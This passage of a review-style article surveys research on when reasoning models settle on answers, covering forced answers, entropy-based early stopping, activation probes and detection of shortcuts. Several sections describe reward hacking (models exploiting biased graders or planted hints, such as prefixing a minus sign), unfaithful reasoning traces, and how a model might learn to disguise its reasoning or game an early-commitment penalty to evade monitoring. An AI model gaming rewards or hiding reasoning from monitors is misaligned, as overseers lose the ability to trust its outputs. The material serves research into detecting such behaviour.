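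Commitment time also can't be known while the model is still writing, because the definition uses the final answer and requires that the lead never changes. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that used only past readings, stopping the model once the margin reached 2 and the last three available readings favoured the same answer. On the three parity tasks, the answer favoured at that point matched the eventual one only 51 to 52% of the time, about chance. On the comparison task, where the preference rarely flipped, it matched 95% of the time. Rules tuned on separate examples did much better, matching at least 89% of the time in every version. However, each tuned rule also waited until the model reached a minimum point in its response, between 35 and 75% of the way through, which is easy to judge with a fixed template but not with open-ended reasoning.

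### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues look for the largest jump instead of the start of a lasting lead. If pᵢ is the model's confidence after sentence i, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the greatest rise:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They mainly define this confidence as the probability of whichever answer leads at that cut, but an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Tracking the final answer is safer because the leading answer's probability can jump before the final answer takes the lead. In the arithmetic example, the leading answer's probability jumps from 0.40 to 0.97 after the second sentence, but the leader is then 408. The probability of 421, the final answer, jumps from 0.01 to 0.97 one sentence later.

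In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS 20B, the biggest rise was typically 4.6 times the next biggest. Gemma 4 26B often reached its biggest rise after 13 to 23% of the trace's tokens, depending on the dataset, while GPT-OSS 20B reached it after 43 to 68%.

Scalena and colleagues dropped traces that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, which favours traces with a large jump in confidence. Their averages also leave out questions the model answered correctly without reasoning, so they don't cover cases where the model settled before reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues kept such cases in their study of forecasting questions. They found that when the model was forced to answer from an empty trace, its answer matched its usual one 67% of the time. But the model had usually not committed by then, because its probabilities were spread over several candidates. Reasoning mostly raised the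 probability of the candidate that was already most likely.

To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on AIME 2025 competition problems, raising or lowering each by up to five. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

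This supports the idea that the text before the boundary mostly determines the answer, but the comparison is uneven. Damaging the earlier text also involved deleting everything after it, so the model had no intact working to use, whereas damaging the later text left all the earlier working in place. A fairer test would keep the rest of the trace in both cases. Damaging the later text at the higher rate also changed 28% of answers, so that text could still affect the answer.

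The wording of a trace is a poor guide to where the answer settles. Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after that point as before it, so a model can write as if it were reconsidering when its forced answer no longer changes.

### Detecting the point while the model is still writing

If the answer has settled, a developer can stop the model there and save the cost of the remaining tokens. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, do this with very little extra computation. After each line of reasoning, they temporarily add the end-of-reasoning marker and a line break, then measure the entropy of the single token that would come next. They don't use an answer phrase, except with older models, which need one for the signal to be informative. They then keep a running mean M and a running variance V of the entropy H:

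M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

With α at about 0.2, the variance mostly reflects the last five lines. After a warm-up of about 20 lines, the model stops once the variance falls below a set limit. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, this cut token use by 13 to 21% without lowering accuracy.

The rule detects when entropy stops changing, at any level. Entropy that stays at 1.5 bits has zero variance, and so does entropy that stays at 0.1 bits. Stopping in both cases makes sense for saving money, because further reasoning may be wasted, but only the low entropy is consistent with the model having settled on an answer. The entropy is also measured over the whole vocabulary, so part of it may be uncertainty about how to begin the reply.

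When a commercial model hides its probabilities, a smaller model can read its text and compute the entropy instead. This entropy reflects the smaller model's uncertainty, so it can help decide when to stop the reasoning but is weak evidence of when the original model settled on its answer.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat the task as change-point detection, a branch of statistics concerned with spotting when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. Every 128 tokens, Xu and colleagues make the model write an answer and average the full-vocabulary entropy over its tokens. From 100 earlier traces they estimate how often each entropy value occurs before the change, f₀(H), and after it, f₁(H). Each new reading then updates a running score S:

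S ← max(0, S + log [f₁(H) / f₀(H)])

Readings that are more typical of the period after the change raise the score. Other readings lower it, but never below zero. The model stops when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and six readings contribute −0.8, +1.1, −1.6, +0.9, +1.4 and +1.2. The score goes 0, 1.1, 0, 0.9, 2.3, 3.5, and the model stops at the sixth reading. The third reading cancels the early +1.1, which could have been a passing guess.

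The threshold also limits false alarms. In theory, a threshold of h gives an average of at least e^h readings before a false alarm, which for a threshold of 3 is about 20 readings, or 2,600 tokens. This figure assumes that readings are independent, but successive readings from the same trace are correlated. Averaged over three models and three hard benchmarks, the method used 11.1% fewer tokens and reached 63.1% accuracy, while two other early-stopping methods reached 59.8% and 58.7%.

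Xu and colleagues conclude that models switch abruptly from uncertainty to confidence. Their average curve exaggerates the abruptness, because they lined up the traces where each one's entropy fell most steeply. Averaging gradual but noisy declines this way would also produce a step at that point. The ratio of 4.6 between the largest and next largest jumps is better evidence of abruptness, at least for GPT-OSS 20B on the questions that Scalena and colleagues kept.

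Neither entropy method checks which answer is most probable. If a model gives a temporary guess high probability for several readings, both methods could stop its reasoning at that guess.

### Reading the answer from activations

Forcing an answer at every cut takes many passes through the model. A probe can avoid these by reading the hidden states that the model computes anyway. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial traces. Probes that read a single token's hidden state performed near chance, so the team used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far.

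Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model that read the partial trace and reported whether the trace had indicated an answer yet. They call reasoning *performative* if the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, because the trace then isn't revealing what the model has settled on. They measured this by how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, where the probe was accurate from the start and the monitor's accuracy began lower and rose. It was only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where both improved together. The gap between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, which scored 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

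Some of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which let it withhold an answer when the partial trace wasn't sufficient. It would therefore name the answer later than a probe even if the trace accurately reflected the model's progress.

In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations were less than half as common per step in these traces as in the rest, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question. However, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when the model reconsidered and when the probe's prediction shifted.

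The probes also worked for early stopping. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the current leading answer was temporary or final. With GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, a cautious setting saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The same probe was less reliable on logic puzzles, where it saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

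A probe has two weaknesses as a test of whether the model has settled. It learns to predict the final answer, so it may detect where the reasoning is likely to lead even if the model hasn't settled on an answer. The model also may not use the information that the probe reads. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carried digits of addition problems from Olmo-3-7B's hidden states, even before the trace began. But when Dalton swapped the part of those states that seemed to hold a carry with its counterpart from a matched problem, the model gave the answer predicted from the swap in at most 12.5% of cases.

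### When free continuation finds an answer that forcing misses

Forced answers can be wrong even when the model would probably reach the right answer if it kept reasoning. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut each trace after its first 10%, forced an answer from that point, and also let the model continue freely from there eight times. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, at least six of the eight continuations were right on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34%. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 92% and 22%. The gap shrank as the cut moved later and was below five percentage points by 70% of the trace.

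One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations gave the right answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another problem was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is the intermediate result f(f(1)).

A model that continues freely from a partial trace can keep reasoning, so its success doesn't establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that models know the answer before they can say it. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of the problems from the question alone, so its success from 10% of the trace may show only that it can solve them with further reasoning.

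Zhou and colleagues distinguish the probability that the model would be right if it stopped now from the probability that it will be right if it continues. Forced answers estimate the first probability, and free continuations estimate the second. Stopping helps only when the first is larger, so even an accurate forecast of the final result can't show by itself when to stop.

Forced answers can understate how far a model has got toward its answer. Wang and Zhu tried five answer phrases, and the gap was 39 to 45 points with phrases that opened a box for the answer and 56 to 94 points with the others. The extra reasoning was the same for every phrase, so the difference must come from the phrase itself. Boppana and colleagues also found that forced answers lagged behind their probes in smaller models, possibly because the prompt was unlike the text those models normally write. An analyst should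 therefore try several phrases and shouldn't treat a failed forced answer as proof that the model had no preference.

Free continuation can also serve as a stopping rule. Wang and Zhu stop the main trace once enough continuations give the correct answer (in calibration runs) or the same answer (in use), then return the most common answer. This shortened the main trace by 68 to 73% for the Qwen3 models and typically took nine calls. But these percentages exclude the tokens in the continuations, so total computation can rise.

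### Does difficulty or the model matter more?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that task difficulty largely determines how early a model settles on an answer, whereas Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more.

| Study | Comparison | Share of trace before the answer settled |
|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B / GPT-OSS 20B | 13–23% / 43–68% |
| Xu and colleagues | Easy / hard problems | 30–34% / 52–56% |
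| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, hard problems | 52% / 56% |
| Wang and Zhu | Easiest / hardest level of MATH-500 | 13% / 63% |
| Wang and Zhu | Qwen3 with reasoning mode on / off | 25–27% / 39–48% |

Wang and Zhu's figures mark the point at which free continuations became reliably correct, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions and models. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that a model could answer without reasoning. These are the easiest questions, where settling comes earliest, so dropping them narrows the range of difficulty and makes its effect look smaller. Xu and colleagues tested three models that all derive from the Qwen series, so their results can't show much about differences between model families. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana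 and colleagues used a probe that could predict the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter version the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

Measuring the settling point as a share of the trace adds to the confusion, because the share also depends on how much the model writes afterward. If a model settles after 500 tokens and then writes 2,000 more to check its answer, the settling point is 20% of the way through the trace. If it used only 500 tokens for checking, the same settling point would be at 50%.

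With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models settled on an answer earlier as a share of the trace but later in tokens. Their traces averaged about 2,880 tokens, and they settled 25 to 27% of the way through, or after roughly 720 to 780 tokens. With reasoning mode off, the traces averaged about 700 tokens, and the models settled 39 to 48% of the way through, or after roughly 270 to 330 tokens. Wang and Zhu also required seven of eight correct continuations with reasoning mode off but only six with it on, which would make the models look slower to settle with it off. Reporting both the share and the number of tokens, and using the same threshold for both modes, would avoid these problems.

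On current evidence, question difficulty has a clear effect on settling within a given model, and models differ widely in how much they write after they settle. It is not yet clear how much models differ in when they settle if they are compared on the same full set of questions.

### When the answer is an action

The same procedure works for an agent choosing its next action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B move through a small text grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They cut off its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and each time made it choose left, right, up or down.

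The probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 over the last quarter. The most probable action stopped changing at a median of 49% through the trace. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the most probable action nearly always stopped changing before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The rise was almost the same when Okcu and colleagues used only the cuts before the text first proposed an action, so copying from the text doesn't explain it.

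The change was gradual, unlike the sudden jumps that Scalena and colleagues found in the same model on maths and science questions. The leading action switched six times on average before it settled. The definitions explain part of the contrast, since Scalena and colleagues looked for the largest jump and Okcu and colleagues looked for the last switch. Scalena and colleagues also selected traces with a large gain in confidence, which Okcu and colleagues did not do.

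The model could change its choice even when it strongly preferred one action. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the second most likely action was correct, then made the model choose again. It switched to the suggested action every time when the eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The model also tended to follow reasoning taken from a different decision. It gave the action that reasoning supported an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that suited the actual grid.

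Editing this agent's hidden states was much less effective at changing its action than editing its written reasoning. Pushing the hidden states towards a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Even so, the agent's preferred action had usually stopped changing long before the agent stated it in the text.

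## Whether early commitment reveals shortcuts or poor reasoning

If a model settles on an answer long before its trace ends, it may have guessed, copied a hint or exploited a faulty grader, then written the rest of the trace to fit. It may also have been able to answer correctly without reasoning. Researchers have looked for guesses and shortcuts by counting the flaws in traces where the model settled early, and by planting shortcuts to see whether models that take them settle sooner.

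### Flaws in early-committed traces

Gai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and sampled several forced answers at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between confidence and cut position, which is 1 if confidence rises at every cut and about 0 if it has no overall trend. They called a trace prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4.

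To count flaws, OpenAI's o3-mini broke each trace into single statements and checked each one against the question and the statements before it. The check covered misread questions, ignored evidence, contradictions, and conclusions that were wrong or unsupported.

| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, early-committed / other | Traces with any flaw, early-committed / other |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday commonsense) | 0.47 / 0.17 | 40.0% / 16.2% |
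| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 / 2.50 | 91.5% / 81.9% |
| LSAT (law-school admission test) | 5.84 / 4.36 | about 94% in both |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 / 1.05 | 66.1% / 63.3% |

The early-committed traces had more flaws on every benchmark, but they had more than twice as many only on CSQA. On MuSR, the difference was so small that it reversed at some other thresholds.

Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correct answers alone. On CSQA, 10.0% of the early-committed traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others. On GPQA, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%. When the threshold was 0.5 instead of 0.4, the gap grew on CSQA (12.5% against 3.7%) and shrank on GPQA (64.5% against 61.0%).

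The CSQA sample also seems to have been small. The published percentages at all nine thresholds are consistent with a set of 197 traces, only 30 of which had a correlation below 0.4. In that case, the 10.0% would be 2 of 20 traces and the 4.8% would be 7 of 146, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on the auditor. When DeepSeek-R1 did the checking, it found flaws in 30.0% of early-committed CSQA traces and 20.4% of the others, a gap less than half the size of the original. Some of the flaws are also doubtful. One is plainly a contradiction, because the model wrote that murder leads to jail and doesn't prevent it, then chose "go to jail" as the thing murder could prevent. But Gai and colleagues illustrate the link with early commitment using a less clear case. The question asked which idea a man who sees criminal justice as a computer program might *not*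 like. The model wrote that he would probably favour the "control model" option, and it answered "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, though ruling out an option the man favours seems a sensible way to answer the question.

### What a rank correlation counts as early

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the readings, so a trace can have a low correlation even if the model didn't commit early. The five trajectories below are invented, and each has readings at all eleven cuts.

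| Share of forced answers matching the final one | When the answer settled | Correlation | Label at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 1.00 | Almost settled at the start | 1.00 | Gradual |
| 1.0 at every cut | At the start | Undefined | None |
| 0 at the first cut, then 1.0 | In the first tenth | 0.50 | Gradual |
| 0 at the first ten cuts, then 1.0 | In the last tenth | 0.50 | Gradual |
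| 0.3 and 0.2 in turn, then 1.0 at the last cut | In the last tenth | 0.15 | Early |

The model in the last row had no stable answer until the very end, yet it counts as prematurely confident. Hard questions probably produce many wavering trajectories like this one, and they also produce more flaws, so difficulty could explain some of the association in the benchmarks. The second row shows the clearest case of early commitment, but its correlation is undefined because a constant can't be ranked. The analyst has to decide separately how to treat such cases.

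Gai and colleagues themselves counted such a case as premature in their study of the arithmetic game. The model, which had stopped writing out its working unless asked, had an average correlation of 0.11 and a trajectory they describe as "low and flat". In this part of the study they compared forced answers with the *correct* answer, so a low, flat trajectory could simply mean that the model kept getting the problem wrong.

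They also tried a second measure, a weighted sum of six readings taken at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the trace:

P = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

A higher score is supposed to mean earlier commitment. The weights add up to zero, so every flat trajectory scores zero, whether the readings are all 1 or all 0.1. The two measures sorted more than 87% of traces the same way, but this agreement is weak support because neither measure distinguishes flat, high trajectories from flat, low ones. A better rule would require a high first reading and the same top answer at every later cut.

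### Catching hints and faulty graders

Planted shortcuts give a more direct test, because the experimenter can remove the shortcut and see whether the answer changes. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, where a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one should be able to earn the reward after writing only a little of its trace.

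TRACE cuts the reasoning trace at several points, samples forced answers at each, and has the grader score them. Its score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace used. In one example, the prompt gave away the answer to a question about triangles in a cube. The model first reached a different answer in its trace and switched to the planted one only at the end, as if correcting itself. Forced answers showed that it could have given the planted answer much earlier. In tests on maths and code, TRACE detected hacking much better than a language model that read the traces.

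TRACE needs a grader and many sampled answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, replaced both with an entropy measurement called ConfLens. After each step, ConfLens closes the trace, opens an answer tag, and computes the negative entropy of the next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary. A trace's score is the area under these values, so it is high if entropy is low from early on. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with shortcut traces as the positive cases.

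| Setting | Shortcut | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | The prompt attributes the correct answer to a Stanford professor | 0.784 | 0.637 |
| Implicit hint | The model trains on prompts that contain the answer without saying so, for example as the question's index number | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Biased grader | The grader used in training also accepts any number divisible by 5 (maths) or any answer containing "2" (code) | 0.904 | 0.773 |

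In the two hint settings, a trace was labelled a shortcut if the model answered correctly with the hint but incorrectly when asked again without it. In the third setting, the same answer was rescored with an unbiased grader and labelled a shortcut if only the biased grader had accepted it. The comparison group consisted of answers that passed without help from the hint or loophole. These labels are stronger than an auditor's count of flaws because they don't rely on anyone's opinion of the trace. They can still be wrong in individual cases. A model that solves a question half the time may fail the second attempt by chance and seem to have depended on a hint it never used.

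An AUROC of 0.784 is useful for choosing which traces to inspect, but it is too low to conclude that a model cheated on a particular question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 traces relied on a hint. With an AUROC near 0.78, a typical threshold would catch two-thirds of them and wrongly flag a quarter of the rest. That is about 33 traces that relied on the hint and 238 that didn't, so only about one in eight flagged traces would be a shortcut.

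Zhang and colleagues also ran TRACE, with eight samples at each cut, on three models with three or four billion parameters. ConfLens had the higher AUROC in all nine code comparisons, by 0.036 on average, and in five of the nine maths comparisons. TRACE did better on implicit hints in maths for every model. The main difference was speed, since ConfLens took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per question and TRACE took about four seconds.

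Small differences in the maths results deserve little weight. One table lists 0.904 for the biased maths grader, and another lists 0.928 for the same model and setting. TRACE's three maths AUROCs for that model also match, to three decimals, those of a different method based on agreement across samples. At least one of these entries may be a copying error.

### When a model just prefers certain answers

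Training with a biased grader can lower entropy even when the model hasn't settled anything about the question. Suppose a model learns that multiples of 5 tend to earn a reward, so it answers "5" when it has no idea. Before training, it might have given each first digit from 1 to 9 the same probability, for an entropy of 3.17 bits. If it now gives "5" a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly among the other digits, the entropy is 1.32 bits. Entropy would fall on every question, including ones the model has not begun to work on.

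In one of the loopholes in the TRACE study, the grader accepted any negative number, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of an otherwise well-reasoned answer. Answers forced at the early cuts were consistently negative, so they all earned the reward and the TRACE score was high, even though the numbers after the minus sign could have differed every time. Entropy at the first token would have the same problem, because the model would put nearly all its probability on the minus sign but might still be very uncertain about the number that follows.

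ConfLens can also miss a preference that shows only in later tokens. In one of its examples, a model trained with the biased grader worked out two parts of a sum, 1 and 15, then answered 15 instead of 16. If the model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, both answers have "1" as their first token, so the entropy after the answer tag can't distinguish them.

The cause of the low entropy may not matter for catching reward hacking, since a learned preference for multiples of 5 is worth finding too. It does matter for concluding that the model settled early on a particular question. A simple check is to average the early answer distributions over many different questions and compute the entropy of the average. If that is also low, the model is giving much the same answer to everything. If each question has low entropy but the average is spread out, the early answers depend on the question.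 Running the model on questions where the favoured answers earn no extra reward would also help.

### Innocent reasons to settle early

A model may settle early because the question is easy for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE scores rise when a model can answer without written reasoning, can guess from a list of options, or has learned to write long traces on easy problems.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared eight models on commonsense, legal, science and multi-step questions. They measured the probability of the final answer after every reasoning step and counted how often the model's answer changed between the start and end of the trace. On average, it changed in 65% of cases for distilled models, 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning-trained models.

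| Model | Type | CSQA, % | LSAT analytical reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 87 → 86 | 34 → 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning-trained | 85 → 84 | 32 → 89 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning-trained | 84 → 87 | 40 → 93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 19 → 86 | 37 → 80 |

The two reasoning-trained models gained almost nothing from their traces on commonsense questions (CSQA) but more than 50 points on logic puzzles. Their early answers on CSQA are therefore little evidence of how they reason when they need to. Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between recall questions and graduate-level science.

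The distilled model's 19% on CSQA is suspicious, because guessing among five options would score about 20% and a closely related instruction-tuned model scored 87% without reasoning. The distilled model probably had the knowledge but couldn't use it when forced to answer in a format it had rarely seen. If so, the 65% figure overstates how much distilled models depend on their reasoning.

Larger models also tend to settle earlier. Gai and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on chemistry questions before any reinforcement learning. The share of prematurely confident traces rose with each increase in size, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, even among correct answers. Gai and colleagues see this as a problem that grows with scale. Boppana and colleagues found that larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled sooner on exam questions, and they attribute this to larger models storing more knowledge.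 The second explanation fits the easy questions better, but neither study rules out the first.

The model may also have computed the answer internally. A language model does a great deal of calculation before it prints its first token, and that may be enough to solve a short problem. This may explain how the small model that compared two sums could settle on an answer before writing out either addition and still usually be right.

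A model that settles on an answer early may still use its trace to check that answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model can consider alternatives in the trace and then return to its first answer. Checking and rationalising can produce the same flat trajectory, but checking should correct more of the answers that start out wrong. Suppose a model starts out nearly certain on 100 questions and is right on 80. If it corrects 12 of the 20 wrong answers during its traces and changes 2 of the 80 right ones to wrong ones, the checking is somewhat effective, even though 86 answers stayed the same. An analyst with an answer key can count these cases by comparing the readings before and after the trace.

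Settling early is also a poor guide to whether the trace is faithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt, either as a professor's opinion or in a hidden-looking data field, and looked at cases where the model switched to it. They called the trace faithful only if it named the suggestion as the reason. In some distilled models, unfaithful traces still raised the suggested answer's probability step by step. With QwQ-32B on GPQA, the suggested answer had a high, stable probability from the start, even when the trace was faithful.

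*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adds that answers mostly stayed the same when the model had a strong prior belief, whereas unfaithful traces were more common when its belief was weak. Cox and colleagues describe a model that knows the right answer and gives it despite a mistaken trace, which is unfaithful but perhaps what a user would want.

Early commitment sometimes leads to wrong answers. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, the model settled on a plan for getting to a car wash in 204 of 210 runs, and in 194 of those it chose to walk, which would leave the car at home. Every run was wrong when the prompt required a structured reply with an early slot for the action, which may have forced the model to choose before it had considered the problem. Nine of the ten correct choices came with reasoning switched on, so reasoning could correct the mistake but rarely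 did.

But most wrong answers don't start out settled. On the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong in *The Image Still Has a Say*, the correct option had a slightly higher average probability before the trace (0.285) than the option the model later chose (0.268). A quarter of the way through the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead. The model was close to guessing at first, and its reasoning seems to have led it to the wrong answer.

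### The shape of the trajectory

Low starting entropy can have many explanations, so the way entropy changes along the trace might be more informative. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems. After each step of a trace, Zhao sampled five continuations of up to 150 tokens and computed the entropy of their final answers. Zhao called a trace monotone if entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats between consecutive steps.

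Monotone traces were right 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%. The total fall in entropy from start to end was almost unrelated to correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Monotone traces were also more accurate in larger tests, at 93.2% against 81.7% on all of GSM8K and 63.7% against 30.4% on MATH-500. Accuracy fell with each further rise in entropy. On MATH-500, it was 43.4% for traces with one rise and 9.7% for those with three or more.

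The advantage of shape over level is less clear than these figures suggest. Entropy after the last step, which ignores shape, ranked answers almost as well as monotonicity. Its error score across all possible cut-offs was 0.313, against 0.311 for monotonicity, 0.310 for preferring shorter traces and 0.398 for random ranking. When Zhao kept the 73.7% of problems with monotone traces, accuracy was 68.8%, but selecting the same number of problems by agreement across three complete samples gave 70.6% and used about half the tokens.

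The monotone label also partly measures how low the entropy is. With only five samples per step, the entropy estimate fluctuates unless the model is almost certain. If a model would give the same answer 90% of the time at every step, all five samples would agree only 59% of the time, and a series of five estimates would avoid any rise only about 20% of the time. A model that is certain throughout would always get the label, so staying at zero entropy is the easiest way to be monotone.

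The results also vary more than a change of questions can explain. Three repeats with other random seeds gave gaps of 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, all below the original 22. The same model answered 63% of the first 300 problems correctly but about 90% of the full set they came from, so something in the set-up besides the questions must have differed.

If a model is certain of the same answer throughout a trace, Zhao would class the trace as monotone and therefore more reliable, while Gai and colleagues would call it prematurely confident. Both findings could be true, because Zhao measured whether the answer was right, while Gai and colleagues counted flaws in the text. A model that knows an easy answer may write a careless explanation and still be correct.

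### Training against early commitment

Gai and colleagues went on to use early commitment as a training signal. They started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several traces for each question and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. From each trace's relative reward A, they subtracted a penalty based on the weighted sum P given earlier:

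A′ = A − ηP

The constant η sets the penalty's weight. Each reading was the share of forced answers that matched the *correct* answer, so the method needs an answer key, as does ordinary training of this kind.

The stated aim is confidence that builds gradually, but the weights give the largest bonus to a trace whose forced answers are wrong for the first half and right for the second. Those readings (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) give P = −0.90, the lowest possible value, while a steady climb from 0 to 1 gives −0.70. Reaching the right answer in the first fifth and reaching it only in the last fifth both give −0.50.

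| Task and model | Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game, hard version (Qwen2.5-3B) | Accuracy | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Arithmetic game, easy version (Qwen2.5-3B) | Accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Science questions (Qwen3-8B) | Accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard maths problems (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Accuracy | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |

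The AIME gain is two more problems out of 30. The gain on the hard arithmetic game is much larger, but the model from the ordinary training run did unusually badly there. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved only 24.0%, hardly more than with one, which suggests that it kept producing nearly the same failed answers. Part of the gain may come from avoiding this repetition.

Another part of the gain comes from extra information about the right answer, because a trace that ends wrongly can still earn a bonus if its forced answers were right at some of the later cuts. When Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to traces with correct final answers, accuracy on the hard game rose by 24 points instead of 42. Penalising early success alone therefore still helped considerably, at least in this game.

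The written reasoning also improved. On the hard game, the share of traces with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5% overall, and from 23.5% to 9.2% among correct answers. The auditor had no part in the reward, so this is better evidence of improvement than a lower penalty score would be. On maths problems with a misleading hint, the share of traces that mentioned the hint rose after training but stayed low, going from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on a harder version of GSM8K.

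Once a model has trained on this signal, a gradual rise in confidence is weaker evidence that the reasoning produced the answer, because the model has learned to produce one. Wang and colleagues expect penalising high TRACE scores to teach a model to hack in ways that keep the score low, for example by using the loophole only after a full trace. They did not test this, but they compare it to earlier findings that models learn to disguise their reasoning when training penalises what a monitor reads in it.

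The penalty used by Gai and colleagues leaves a similar loophole. It gives the most weight to the reading from the empty trace, which is the same for every trace the model writes for a question, apart from sampling noise. That reading can't favour one trace over another, so only the early text can make a difference. A model could lower its early readings by starting with a wrong candidate answer, since forced answers often repeat whatever the trace has just named. It would then appear to find the right answer halfway through, even if it would have given that answer without any reasoning.

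The higher accuracy and lower flaw counts make it unlikely that the models learned only this trick. To find out how much of the trick they learned, a developer could delete the wrong candidates from the early text and force the answers again, or train a probe to predict the final answer from the hidden states before the trace begins. These tests stay informative only while the developer keeps them out of the reward.

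## Why low entropy after reasoning does not show that an answer is right

Answer-token entropy is usually low by the end of a reasoning trace, whether the model settled on its answer early or late. Reasoning lowers entropy on wrong answers too, and it often makes entropy less useful for detecting them. A developer therefore can't safely accept the low-entropy answers and have a person check only the rest.

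### More certain, including when wrong

Fu and colleagues ran their direct and step-by-step prompts on seven models and more than 15,000 MMLU questions, and recorded the probability of the option each model chose, a measure closely related to entropy. Reasoning raised the average probability in all seven models. The probability rose for both right and wrong answers, and more for the wrong ones.

Part of that difference may arise because a lower starting probability has more room to rise. A right answer that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while a wrong answer that starts at 0.60 can gain up to 0.40. The wrong answers in the two conditions also come from partly different questions, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others.

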